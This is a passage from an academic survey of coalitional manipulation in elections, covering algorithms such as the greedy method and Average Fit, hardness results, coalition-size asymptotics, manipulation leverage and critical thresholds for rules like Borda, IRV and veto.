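Betzler and colleagues' proof uses a coalition of two and only three outsiders, so the problem can be hard with just five voters if there are many candidates. With two outsiders it is easy, as Shen, Tang and Deng show in *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020). Each member reverses a different outsider's ballot and then moves T to the top. A ballot and its reverse together give each candidate m−1 points, so no rival can end with more than 2(m−1). T gets that many from the two members alone, so it at least ties for first. If one outsider's vote counts for even slightly more than one, the problem becomes NP-hard. Shen and colleagues conjecture that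 Borda manipulation is hard exactly when the outsiders have more total weight than the coalition.

### Elimination rules and a single voter

Under elimination rules, one voter's ballot can decide who is eliminated first, and each elimination changes the remaining candidates' scores. Davies and colleagues use this to show that manipulating Baldwin's rule is hard. They start with the problem of deciding whether some triples from a given list cover every item in a set exactly once. Their election has a candidate for each item, a candidate for each triple, the candidate T whom the voter wants to elect, and a strong rival, B. When a triple's candidate is eliminated, the candidates for its three items lose support relative to T and are eliminated next. T outlasts B only if all the item candidates are eliminated before B. The voter chooses which triple candidates leave early by ranking them last,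 so finding a ballot that elects T means solving the covering problem.

Elimination also makes veto harder to manipulate. A single voter can easily manipulate veto itself, but Davies, Narodytska and Walsh (2012) proved in *Eliminating the Weakest Link* that the problem is NP-hard when the candidate with the most last places is eliminated in each round. The same holds for Coombs' rule, which stops once a candidate has a majority of first places. But they also constructed an artificial rule that is hard to manipulate and becomes easy to manipulate when elimination is added.

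### The greedy method

Zuckerman and his co-authors extended the single-voter method for Borda to coalitions. The members fill in their ballots one after another. Each ranks T first, then the other candidates from lowest to highest current score, so that the strongest rival comes last.

Suppose two outsiders vote C>A>B>T and B>C>A>T, and a tie for first place counts as a win for T. The scores develop as follows.

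| Ballot added | A | B | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' two ballots | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| T>A>B>C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| T>A>B>C | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| T>C>B>A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The greedy method needs three members, but two are enough. If they vote T>B>A>C and T>A>C>B, all four candidates finish with six points. These are the two outsiders' ballots reversed, which puts T on top of both. The greedy method misses this solution because its first ballot leaves the three rivals tied, and its second must then give one of them two points, putting that rival ahead of T.

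Zuckerman and colleagues proved that if n members can cast ballots that elect T, the greedy method succeeds with n+1 members.

The proof uses a group G of strong rivals. G starts with whoever leads after the outsiders have voted, and grows to include every rival whom the greedy method ever ranks below a member of G. The members of G therefore always occupy the bottom places on the coalition's ballots, which gives them the fewest possible points in total. Their average score is then as low as a coalition of that size can make it, and T's score is as high as it can be. If T's score isn't above G's average, some member of G will at least tie with T whatever the coalition does. So whenever n members can elect T outright, the greedy method puts T above G's average.

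T may still be behind the leading member of G, but one extra ballot is enough for T to win. The method always gives the fewest points to whoever is ahead, so when the members of G are ranked by score, neighbours are never more than one point apart. The leader is therefore at most (m−2)/2 points above G's average. The extra ballot adds m−1 points to T's score and raises G's average by at most (m−2)/2. After it is counted, the leader of G is at most m−2 points above G's previous average, while T is more than m−1 points above it.

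The hardness result therefore offers limited protection against manipulation. For any target candidate, there is a smallest coalition size that can succeed. Smaller coalitions always fail, and larger ones can use the greedy method. Only a coalition of exactly the smallest size may face a difficult calculation, which it can avoid by recruiting one more member. With weighted votes, one extra member is enough if their vote weighs as much as the heaviest vote already in the coalition.

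The guarantee is weaker for maximin, where a greedy coalition may need up to twice as many members as an optimal one. Each ballot that puts T first raises T's score by one, while the highest rival score rises by at most one over any two consecutive greedy ballots. If n members can elect T, T starts fewer than n points behind the leader. With 2n greedy ballots, T gains 2n points and the highest rival score rises by at most n, so T wins.

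This analysis doesn't carry over to Copeland, because adding a member can hurt the coalition. Zuckerman and his co-authors give an election with six voters and four candidates in which T is the sole winner. T beats two rivals, who tie with each other. A seventh voter must break that tie, and the rival who gains from this keeps T from winning outright. Allowing members to abstain solves this.

### When the coalition cannot recruit

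Keller, Hassidim and Hazon (2017), in *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in General Scoring Rules*, object that adding a member is a strong assumption. Under Borda, one more ballot can improve T's score relative to the leading rival in proportion to the number of candidates, and a coalition may have nobody left to recruit. With the coalition's size fixed, they found elections in which the best ballots make T win by at least m/3 points but the greedy method fails to elect T.

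Their own algorithm keeps the number of members k fixed and tries to minimise the highest score among T's rivals. It first decides how to distribute the coalition's points by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently. It then rounds the solution to get ballots and repairs any that are invalid. If some ballots elect T by a margin of order k√(m log m), the algorithm finds winning ballots with high probability. This improves on the greedy method when the coalition is small and there are many candidates.

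The algorithm also works for other scoring rules and for weighted votes. The margin it requires depends on how much the rule's weights differ between positions about √(m log m) places apart. Rules whose weights fall gradually therefore have a better guarantee than rules with a sudden drop.

### How often hard cases arise

Davies and her co-authors used simulations to test how difficult it is to manipulate typical Borda elections, comparing three fast methods with exact solutions. Besides the greedy method, they tested two that treat all the coalition's points as one pool. With two members and four candidates, the pool contains two each of the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0. They proved that if every candidate receives as many scores as there are members, the scores can always be rearranged into valid ballots. Largest Fit gives the highest remaining score to the rival with the fewest points. Average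 Fit divides each rival's gap by the number of scores it has yet to receive, and gives a score first to the rival with the largest result. Both find the two-ballot solution in the example above.

The simulated elections had 4 to 128 candidates and 4 to 128 outsiders. Some used impartial culture, a random model that draws each voter's ranking independently, with all rankings equally likely. Others used an urn model that makes repeated rankings more common, with about a 50% chance that the second voter agrees with the first. The table gives the share of elections in which each method used the fewest possible coalition members.

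| Model | Elections solved exactly | Greedy | Largest Fit | Average Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 32,502 | 74.9% | 83.0% | 98.7% |
| Urn model | 31,529 | 76.3% | 41.7% | 99.7% |

An exact solver needed more than an hour for only 178 of the generated elections. The computational hardness of manipulating Borda elections therefore gives little protection in practice, even when the coalition is only just large enough to succeed.

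The same methods did worse against Nanson's and Baldwin's rules. In 3,000 elections with five candidates and five outsiders, Average Fit was optimal about three-quarters of the time for each rule, against more than 99% for Borda. The greedy method's guarantee also fails. In one family of Baldwin elections with seven candidates and 42n voters, the method uses at least 10n more coalition members than necessary. These results suggest that simple methods work less well against elimination rules. They don't show that small elections are safe, because with five candidates and five outsiders a computer can search the possible ballots directly.

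In *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, Walsh examined veto elections with three candidates and weighted votes, where the coalition may have to split its weight precisely between vetoes of the two rivals. Between 36 and 196 outsiders voted at random, and each data point covered 10,000 elections. The chance that the coalition could elect its target, T, rose smoothly with the ratio of the coalition's size to the square root of the number of outsiders. An algorithm for dividing numbers into equal groups settled every case with almost no search, even at coalition sizes where success was uncertain. Random votes usually leave the rivals so far apart that a precise split is unnecessary, or leave T so far behind that no split would help.

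Walsh found hard cases only by constructing them. He made every outsider rank T last and gave the coalition exactly twice the outsiders' total weight, so that T won only if the coalition divided its weight equally. The search then took much longer as the weights grew. These elections closely resemble those in the hardness proof for veto. Adding one random voter, with a weight similar to a coalition member's, made the problem easy again.

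Computing a manipulation is harder under IRV, where the problem is NP-hard even for a single voter. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) reports that Walsh nevertheless found IRV easy to manipulate in experiments. An earlier study by Tom Coleman and Vanessa Teague found that fairly small coalitions could change the order of elimination, but that a simple greedy method failed in most random elections.

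Coleman and Teague's exact method from 2007 is still the fastest known for coalitions under instant-runoff voting (IRV), according to *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026). Its running time is proportional to m!·n, where m is the number of candidates and n the number of voters. With 1,000 voters and five candidates, that is about 120,000 steps, which take a computer almost no time. With 20 candidates, it is more than two billion trillion. How well this difficulty protects an election from manipulation therefore depends on the number of candidates. For almost any profile from real election data, Durand's software can tell whether a coalition could manipulate the result, even under several rules that are NP-hard to manipulate.

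### Random false ballots

Other results concern voters who make no calculation. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, draw a profile under impartial culture and replace one voter's ranking with a random one. For each voter, this has some probability of producing a winner the voter prefers to the original one.

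Their theorem gives a lower bound on the sum of these probabilities over all voters. Suppose that making the rule a dictatorship would require changing the winner in at least a share ε of profiles, and that each of the three candidates wins in at least a share ε of profiles. The sum is then at least a constant times ε⁶, however many voters there are. If the rule also treats all candidates alike, the sum is at least a constant times ε². So for fixed ε, a randomly chosen voter who casts a random ballot succeeds with a probability that falls no faster than 1/n, where n is the number of voters.

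The proof shows that if random lies rarely help, the choice between A and B depends little on how voters rank C. As in Gibbard's argument, one can then use the voting rule to construct a collective ranking, which very rarely contains cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem imply that such a ranking is close to a dictatorship or nearly always puts the same candidate at the top or the bottom, and the voting rule then has the same defect.

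The theorem shows that manipulable profiles can't be extremely rare, but it doesn't show much about how hard manipulations are to compute. With three candidates, a voter can try all six possible ballots, so difficulty matters more when there are more candidates. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, covered that case for rules that treat candidates alike. If such a rule is at distance ε from every dictatorship, at least a fraction 10⁻⁴ε²n⁻³m⁻³⁰ of profiles is manipulable with n voters and m ≥ 4 candidates. A manipulation can be found by choosing a voter at random and shuffling four neighbouring candidates on that voter's ballot. The paper concluded that computational hardness cannot hide manipulations completely.

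*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) removed the condition that the rule treat candidates alike. Its lower bound is ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶).

These bounds shrink polynomially, so a program that keeps trying random changes will find a manipulation in a polynomial number of attempts. That number may still be extremely large. With 100 voters and four candidates, the 2009 bound is below 10⁻²⁸. With ten voters and three candidates, the 2011 bound is below 10⁻¹⁸⁵. The true frequencies may be far higher, but the theorems don't show this. They therefore rule out one kind of perfect protection but don't measure the risk in an actual election.

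Friedgut and colleagues gave three reasons why computational hardness might still protect against manipulation. Real votes are far from uniformly random, the bound for more than three candidates covered only rules that treat candidates alike, and only a few voters might have successful manipulations while most could find none. The 2011 result removed the second reason, but the other two remain.

### Single-peaked voters

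Hardness proofs use complicated sets of ballots, which some electorates would never cast. In *The Shield that Never Was* (2009), Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues showed that many of the proofs fail when all voters, including the coalition, must submit single-peaked rankings. Davies and her co-authors note a similar result for all rules that elect the Condorcet winner, including Nanson's and Baldwin's.

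When ballots are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the candidate at the median peak is the Condorcet winner, so all of these rules elect that candidate. The coalition can therefore find out whether it can elect T by putting T first on all its ballots and checking whether T becomes the median. If the members' true preferences are also single-peaked, no coalition would want to misreport them, because the median rule is group strategy-proof.

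The loss of computational hardness matters more for rules that can fail to elect the Condorcet winner. Faliszewski and colleagues argue that using the median rule for single-peaked electorates does not solve the problem, because the voting rule is usually fixed before anyone knows what the voters' preferences look like.

Some manipulation problems remain hard when voters are single-peaked. Walsh proved that manipulating IRV with weighted votes is NP-hard for three or more candidates. Adding candidates can make manipulation easier under some rules. If each voter votes against three candidates, a weighted coalition's problem is easy with up to four candidates, NP-hard with five, and easy again with six or more.

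### The case for hardness

Defenders of the approach accept that a hardness proof doesn't guarantee that manipulation is hard in typical cases. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) argues that such a proof is a necessary first step, because a problem that is easy in every case can't be hard in typical cases. On this view, the easy rows of the table are more definite. A coalition can always compute its ballots efficiently under Schulze, but experiments are still needed to show how hard this typically is under IRV with many candidates. The paper also argues that hardness is a suitable defense in elections among software agents, which have limited computing power and no human intuition.

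Software agents could also be a reason not to rely on computational hardness. An agent that can't solve every case can still run Average Fit, and Zuckerman and his co-authors point out that agents, unlike people, can be designed to look for manipulations constantly. Walsh (2010) concluded in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* that his experiments increased the concern that complexity might not be a barrier at all.

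Hardness can also be a drawback. Gaspers and colleagues note that under the Schulze rule, an election officer can quickly work out when to stop collecting ballots. Under a rule that is hard to manipulate, the officer faces the same hard problem as the coalition.

Calculations much easier than NP-hard problems may be enough to deter human voters. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* cites experiments by Karine Van der Straeten and colleagues (2010) as evidence that the effort of working out an advantageous ballot under IRV can discourage people from trying. This effort protects against individuals who calculate for themselves, but much less against a party that does the calculation once by computer and tells its supporters how to vote.

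## How many voters a coalition needs

A coalition that can work out which ballots to cast still needs enough members to change the result. That number depends mainly on how close the election is, so estimating it in general requires a model of how votes are distributed. Theorists usually start with impartial culture, a model in which each voter is equally likely to have any ranking of the candidates.

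### The square-root law

Under impartial culture with three candidates, each voter is equally likely to rank A, B or C first. In a plurality election, a vote for A widens A's lead over B by one, a vote for B narrows it by one, and a vote for C leaves it unchanged. With n voters, A's lead over B therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(2n/3). The standard deviation is about 82 votes with 10,000 voters and 816 with a million, so the typical gap grows only tenfold when the electorate grows a hundredfold.

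Each supporter of C who switches to B cuts A's lead over B by one, so the coalition has to be about as large as the lead. There are plenty of potential members, because one voter in six ranks C>B>A. With a million voters, a coalition of 50 well-chosen voters can change the winner in only about 7% of elections, while a coalition of 5,000 almost always can.

The same threshold applies to many voting rules besides plurality. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein showed in 2007 that, under scoring rules, a coalition that grows more slowly than √n almost never changes the result of a large election, while one that grows faster can almost always elect any candidate. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended this in 2008 to generalised scoring rules, which count the voters who submit each ranking and choose the winner by whether certain weighted sums of those counts are positive, negative or zero.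 Nearly all common voting rules have this form.

In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) proved the result for large coalitions under any rule that treats all voters alike. They assumed that voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, that every ranking has some minimum probability, and that every candidate keeps a real chance of winning. Under these assumptions, in almost every profile, any given candidate can be elected by changing a number of ballots proportional to the square root of the number of voters. A coalition some constant times larger will almost certainly include that many holders of every possible ranking. Because the outcome depends only on how many voters submit each ranking, the coalition can make all the necessary changes itself.

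The proof shows how fast the required coalition grows with the number of voters, n, but it doesn't give a realistic coalition size. For three equally popular candidates and a 90% chance of success, its formula requires about 386√n members, which is more than the whole electorate when there are fewer than about 149,000 voters.

Mossel and colleagues also showed that, under generalised scoring rules with n voters, the chance that a given coalition of c√n members can change the winner rises smoothly from zero towards one as c increases. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) reports experiments with IRV in which a coalition of about √n members who all cast the same ballot could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time. The curve of success rate against coalition size did not become steeper in larger electorates.

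### What each extra member adds

These results concern a coalition's power to change the winner, whether or not its members want the change. Xia also analysed coalitional manipulation, where the members must prefer the new winner. Under impartial culture, with n voters and a fixed number of candidates, the chance that some coalition of at most B voters can manipulate is of order min(B/√n, 1). This holds for IRV, maximin, Copeland, ranked pairs, Schulze and every scoring rule with whole-number weights.

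The formula reflects how the leader's margin varies, which is over a range proportional to √n. Small margins are all about equally likely, so the chance of a margin no greater than B is roughly proportional to B. Under plurality with three candidates and 10,000 voters, one voter can manipulate about 1.5% of elections and ten voters about 14%. Each extra member raises the chance of manipulation by about the same amount until the coalition's size approaches √n.

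For IRV and most scoring rules, the best earlier lower bound on the probability that a single voter can manipulate the election was of order 1/n⁶⁷, from quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Xia's result raises it to order 1/√n. This bound can't be used to rank the rules, because the omitted constants differ between rules and may grow exponentially with the number of candidates.

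Electing the candidate who came last is much harder than just changing the winner. Under scoring rules other than veto, the chance that a coalition of B voters out of n can do it with m candidates is of order min(B/√n, 1)^(m−1), because all m scores must be close together. Ignoring constants, a coalition with a tenth of √n members can change the winner in one election in ten, but with three candidates it can elect the last-placed one in only one in a hundred. Under veto, no coalition that wants to elect the last-placed candidate can do so.

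### The smallest coalition under scoring rules

Pritchard and Wilson (2009) worked out the constants for scoring rules under impartial culture in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*. Let the weights run from w₁ = 1 for first place to wₘ = 0 for last, and let A be the winner and B the runner-up. In a large electorate, the smallest coalition is almost always nearly the same size as one that elects B using only voters who rank B immediately above A. These voters can change the gap between A and B the most, because their truthful ballots do the least to separate the two.

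Let zᵢ be the number of recruits who rank B in place i and A in place i+1. The coalition's size is approximately the smallest total z₁ + … + zₘ₋₁ that meets two conditions, with no zᵢ negative:

- Σ(1 − wᵢ + wᵢ₊₁)zᵢ is at least A's score minus B's score.
- Σ(1 − wᵢ)zᵢ is at least the average candidate's score minus B's score.

Each recruit moves B to the top, adding 1 − wᵢ to B's score, and A to the bottom, subtracting wᵢ₊₁ from A's score. The first condition therefore lets B catch up with A. The second lets B reach the average score, which any winner must reach because the total number of points is fixed. Once B can reach the average, the recruits can arrange the other candidates so that none of them overtakes B.

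Under plurality, the smallest coalition size is A's lead in votes. Under Borda, it is A's lead in ordinary Borda points divided by m−2, since a recruit who ranks B one place above A can increase B's margin over A on their ballot from one point to m−1 by ranking B first and A last.

Under veto, the candidate with the fewest last places wins. If B has no more last places than the average candidate, the number of voters a coalition needs to elect B instead of A is the number of last places B has minus the number A has. Otherwise no coalition can elect B, because voters who prefer B to A never rank B last and so cannot reduce B's total.

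The formulas give these results for three candidates and 10,000 voters:

| Rule | Average smallest coalition | Elections 25 voters can manipulate | Elections 200 voters can manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 49 | 34% | almost all |
| Borda | 85 | 20% | 93% |
| Veto | no coalition in half of elections | 29% | 50% |

The safest rule is thus Borda against small coalitions and veto against large ones. The comparison changes when there are more candidates. With ten candidates and 10,000 voters, the smallest coalition that can manipulate the result averages 17 voters under plurality, 20 under Borda and 28 under a rule that gives one point to each candidate in the top half of a ballot. Pritchard and Wilson warn that impartial culture is least convincing in this case, because it makes all ten candidates about equally popular.

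The approximation also needs a large electorate, where suitable recruits are always available. In their example with eight voters, two rank A>C>B, two A>B>C, three B>C>A and one C>A>B. The Borda scores are 9 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C. A voter with the ranking C>B>A could tie B with A by voting B>C>A, but there is none. The three supporters of B already give B as many points as they can and A none, so they can only manipulate the result by electing C. For C to win outright, all three have to vote C>B>A.

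Pritchard and Wilson chose impartial culture because it produces close elections, which are the easiest to manipulate. They acknowledge that close elections under a more realistic model might differ from these.

### When there is a clear favourite

Suppose instead that each voter independently ranks A>B>C with probability 45%, B>C>A with 35% and C>B>A with 20%, as in the 100-voter election. Under plurality, A's expected lead over B is then a tenth of the electorate. The coalition needs about 1,000 members with 10,000 voters, and about 100,000 with a million. Chance typically changes the lead by only about 900 votes in the larger electorate, so a coalition of √n = 1,000 members has almost no chance of overcoming it.

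There may also be too few willing voters. If B's supporters ranked A second and only a quarter of C's supporters preferred B to A, B could get at most about 40% of the votes and C at most 20%, so no coalition could defeat A.

Xia's main theorem covers both close and lopsided elections. It imagines an adversary who gives each voter a probability distribution over rankings, chosen from a permitted set in which every ranking has a positive probability. The voters then draw their rankings independently. For any particular change of winner that is possible at all, the theorem distinguishes three situations:

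- Some mixture of the permitted distributions leaves the election on the boundary between the two winners. The chance of manipulation then rises with the coalition's size until it reaches about √n.
- Every mixture keeps the election away from that boundary, but a large enough coalition could cross it. The chance is then exponentially small until the coalition reaches a certain fraction of the electorate.
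- Even an unlimited coalition could not make the change from any mixture. The chance is then exponentially small for every coalition size.

The square-root law can therefore apply even when individual voters lean towards some candidates. In Xia's example, one distribution makes A>B>C, A>C>B and B>C>A three times as likely as the other three rankings, and a second distribution does the reverse. If half the voters draw from each, their leanings cancel out and all six rankings are equally common overall, so the election can be just as close as one in which voters have no leanings.

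Xia also considers an adversary who can alter a fixed share of the ballots after they are randomly drawn. However small that share is, the chance that a single voter can manipulate no longer tends to zero when the permitted distributions include a balanced mixture. With a million ballots, an adversary who can alter 1% of them can change 10,000, far more than the usual lead. This model allows for strongly correlated votes, but it is a worst case, and the adversary makes most of the changes that a coalition would otherwise have to make.

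The fraction of the electorate that a coalition needs still depends on the voting rule. Suppose that 10% of 100,000 voters share a ranking of ten candidates that begins A>B, while the rest vote as in impartial culture. Under plurality, A leads B by about 10,000 votes, so electing B takes about 10,000 recruits. Under Borda, A leads by about 10,000 points, but each recruit can reduce that lead by eight points, so about 1,250 recruits are enough.

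If enough voters share a ranking, no coalition, however large, can manipulate the election. For Borda, Durand puts the critical share at (m−2)/(m+1), where m is the number of candidates, which is 25% with three candidates and 73% with ten. Plurality also has a critical share, and in Durand's simulations the change from vulnerable to safe becomes more abrupt as the number of voters grows.

### How many truthful votes equal one false vote

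A group can also recruit more supporters instead of asking its existing ones to lie. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using a measure called manipulation leverage. This is the smallest number k such that adding k or more truthful copies of a voter's ballot always gives that voter a result at least as good as their best false ballot would. A strategy-proof rule has a leverage of zero.

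In one example with 101 voters and four candidates, voter 1 ranks A>B>C>D, another voter ranks D>A>B>C, 25 rank B>C>D>A, 25 rank C>D>A>B and 49 rank D>C>B>A. D wins under both Borda and IRV. If voter 1 alone changes their ballot to put C first, C wins under both rules, and voter 1 prefers C to D.

Under Borda, D leads C by 225 points to 224. Each truthful copy of voter 1's ballot gives C one point and D none, so two copies are enough to elect C however ties are broken. Under IRV, the copies go to A, who is eliminated first until there are about 24 copies. Even after that, D can still win if ties go D's way. A needs 100 copies for a majority, which guarantees voter 1 a result at least as good as C.

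The maximum over all profiles is as follows, for n voters and m candidates.

| Rule | Truthful copies needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Borda | m−2 |
| Plurality | about n/2 |
| Maximin | about n(m−2)/(m−1) |
| IRV, plurality with runoff | n−1 |
| Veto | no number is enough |

The same arithmetic gives both Borda's value and the size of its smallest coalition. A false ballot can shift at most m−2 points between two candidates in the voter's favour, and every truthful copy shifts at least one. Under plurality, a false ballot may give a decisive vote to a voter's second choice, while truthful copies all go to the voter's favourite, who may have no other support and so may need about half the votes to win. Under veto, truthful copies always give a voter's first and second choices the same score, but a false ballot can give them different scores.

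Any rule that treats voters alike and lets every candidate win has a leverage of at least m−2 for some number of voters. Borda therefore has the lowest possible leverage among rules whose leverage stays bounded as voters are added. This is possible partly because Borda doesn't always elect the favourite of a majority. Berker and colleagues show that, when n is odd, any rule that treats voters alike and always elects the Condorcet winner has a leverage of at least (n−1)/2.

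The measure makes no assumption about how votes are distributed, but it describes only the worst case, not how often a lie helps. Studies that count manipulable profiles often find more of them under Borda than under other rules. The rule that gives points to the top half of each ballot required the largest coalitions in the ten-candidate example, yet its leverage is infinite because it gives first and second place the same number of points.

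For groups, the measure is most useful when all members have the same ranking, as when a party leader decides whether to ask supporters to vote tactically or to get more of them to the polls. Under Borda with ten candidates, nine truthful ballots from such a group always give it a result at least as good as one false ballot does. Asking for tactical votes may also drive supporters away. Berker and colleagues cite Australian parties that lost support after issuing tactical instructions for IRV elections.

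Coalitions whose members have different rankings are harder to assess. Berker and colleagues tried adding the same number of copies of each member's truthful ballot, and found that under Copeland no number may be enough to do as well as misreporting. In their example, one member ranks C>B>A>D>E and the other E>D>B>A>C. They can elect B instead of A by both putting B first, which turns B's narrow defeats by C and D into victories. But their truthful rankings agree only that B is better than A, and B already wins that comparison. In every other comparison, the two ballots cancel out, so A keeps winning however many copies of both are added. Giving the two members different numbers of copies might change this, but Berker and colleagues leave that case open.

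## How often coalitions can change the winner under different rules

The manipulability rate of a voting rule is the share of profiles in which some coalition, of any size, can manipulate the result. In a random model, it is the probability that the model produces such a profile. The rate includes every profile where manipulation is possible, whether or not any coalition would attempt it.

### Why random votes cannot rank the rules

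Large elections under impartial culture are so close that a coalition rarely has too few members to change the winner. In *Statistical Manipulatability of Social Choice Functions*, Kim and Roush (1996) found that for many common rules the manipulability rate tends to 1 as the electorate grows. If the rate tends to 1 for both plurality and Borda, this limit cannot show which of them is safer.

A few rules, including veto, stay below 1 in this limit. Dominique Lepelley and Fabrice Valognes proved that IRV also does with three candidates. But with three candidates, no rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike has a limit of zero.

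Another random model treats every possible division of the voters among the rankings as equally likely, which makes lopsided electorates more common. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy (2020), in *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules*, calculated how often coalitions can change the winner in very large electorates, exactly for three candidates and by simulation for four and five.

| Rule | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates |
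|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 29.2% | 87.4% | 99.5% |
| Borda | 50.3% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| Veto | 51.9% | 87.1% | 97.2% |

Of the three rules, veto is the most vulnerable to coalitions when there are three candidates and the least vulnerable when there are five. Even then, coalitions can change the winner in more than 97% of cases under all three rules. Five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways, and dividing voters randomly among so many rankings seldom gives any candidate a large lead.

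### A model with one favoured ranking

Real elections usually have a candidate who is stronger than the rest. The economists Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent proposed a model of this in 1967. Each voter independently holds a reference ranking, say A>B>C>D>E, with probability θ, and otherwise draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. The model is the same as impartial culture when θ = 0, and all voters agree when θ = 1.

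For any θ above zero, a large electorate almost certainly has a Condorcet winner, because A is ahead of each rival on more than half the ballots. Under impartial culture, the probability of having no Condorcet winner stays above zero however many people vote. Condorcet winners are very common in real data, so the model with a favoured ranking fits better on this point.

In his 2025 paper on IRV, Durand used this model to compare plurality, plurality with runoff and IRV. For each rule, the manipulability rate tends to 1 as the electorate grows if θ is below the rule's critical value, and to 0 if θ is above it.

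Suppose there are five candidates and θ is 20%. Under plurality, A gets 36% of the votes, made up of the 20% who hold the reference ranking and a fifth of the 80% who vote randomly. Half of the random voters, or 40% of the electorate, prefer B to A. If they all vote for B, B wins. With θ at 25%, A gets 40% of the votes and only 37.5% of the electorate prefers B to A, so the coalition fails. The same percentages apply to coalitions for C, D or E.

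For m candidates, A's share of the vote is θ + (1−θ)/m, and the share of voters who prefer a given rival is (1−θ)/2. The coalition succeeds if

(1−θ)/2 > θ + (1−θ)/m.

Multiplying by 2m and collecting terms gives (m−2)(1−θ) > 2mθ, or

θ < (m−2)/(3m−2).

The shares in an actual electorate differ from these expected values by chance, but the differences shrink as more people vote. If θ is clearly below or above the critical value, a coalition can therefore change the winner either in almost every large election or in almost none, depending on which side θ is on. Durand showed that the rate approaches its limit exponentially fast. When θ exactly equals the critical value, his simulations suggest that the rate settles between 0 and 1, at a higher value when there are more candidates.

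A coalition for B has a harder task under plurality with runoff, because A beats every rival in the second round whatever the coalition does. The coalition has to keep A out of that round by putting two candidates ahead of A in the first. With five candidates and θ at 20%, B and C would each need more than 36% of the votes, or more than 72% together, but the coalition has only 40% to distribute and voters outside it give C only another 8%. The critical value of θ for m candidates is (m−3)/(5m−3), or about 9% with five.

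Borda is much more vulnerable to coalitions. With five candidates, a voter with the reference ranking gives A only one point more than B. A random voter who ranks A above B gives A two points more on average, while a coalition member can give B four points more than A. Half of the random voters are in each of these two groups, so together they give B a lead of 1−θ points per voter, averaged over the whole electorate. The reference voters reduce this lead by θ points, so B beats A when θ is below 50%.

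Under veto, the reference ranking gives A no advantage over B, C or D, because everyone who holds it ranks E last. Agreement among voters can even help a coalition. At θ = 0, the half of the electorate that prefers B to A would need all its ballots to give each of the other four candidates as many last places as B, so chance decides whether it succeeds. When θ is above zero, the reference voters give E some of the last places it needs, so the coalition no longer needs all its ballots. Veto's limiting rate is therefore below 1 under impartial culture (θ = 0) but equals 1 for every θ strictly between 0 and 1.

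### Thresholds for other rules

In 2026 Durand extended the analysis to most of the standard rules that use rankings. Several of them are new here:

- Young's rule elects the candidate who becomes the Condorcet winner after the removal of the fewest voters.
- Dodgson's rule, named after Charles Dodgson, elects the candidate who becomes the Condorcet winner after the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots.
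- Kemeny's rule finds the ranking that conflicts least with the voters' preferences between pairs of candidates, and elects the candidate at the top of it. Slater's rule does the same with the results of the head-to-head comparisons.
- Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.
- Bucklin's rule counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until someone has a majority. The candidate with the highest count at that point wins.
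- The Kim–Roush rule repeatedly removes every candidate with more last places than average.

Durand's version of Coombs' rule removes the candidate with the most last places in every round, even when a candidate has a majority of first places. The table gives the critical value of θ, and a lower value means the rule is safer from manipulation.

| Rules | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
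|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality with runoff | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Plurality | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Black, Slater, Copeland | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coombs | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Bucklin | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Kim–Roush | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
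| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For Slater with three candidates, and for Copeland with three or four, the value can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25, depending on how the rule breaks ties.

The ranking of voting rules by vulnerability to coalitions changes with the number of candidates. Plurality with runoff is less vulnerable than maximin with up to eight candidates, equally vulnerable with nine, and more vulnerable with ten or more. Plurality is less vulnerable than Black's rule with up to five candidates and more vulnerable with seven or more.

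Some rules have no critical value. For example, a rule could use plurality when the number of voters is even and plurality with runoff when it is odd. With five candidates and θ at 15%, large elections under this rule are almost always manipulable if the number of voters is even and almost never if it is odd.

### Why IRV resists

IRV's critical value is zero because of what Durand calls super Condorcet winners. A candidate is one if, for every set of k candidates that includes them, more than 1/k of the voters rank them above all the others in the set. For sets of two, this is the definition of a Condorcet winner.

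Suppose A is a super Condorcet winner and a coalition wants to elect B instead. In any round where both remain, the voters whose top remaining candidate is A prefer A to B, so they are outside the coalition and their ballots still count for A. Because A is a super Condorcet winner, these ballots give A more than the average number of votes. The candidate IRV eliminates never has more than the average, so A cannot be eliminated before B, and B cannot win.

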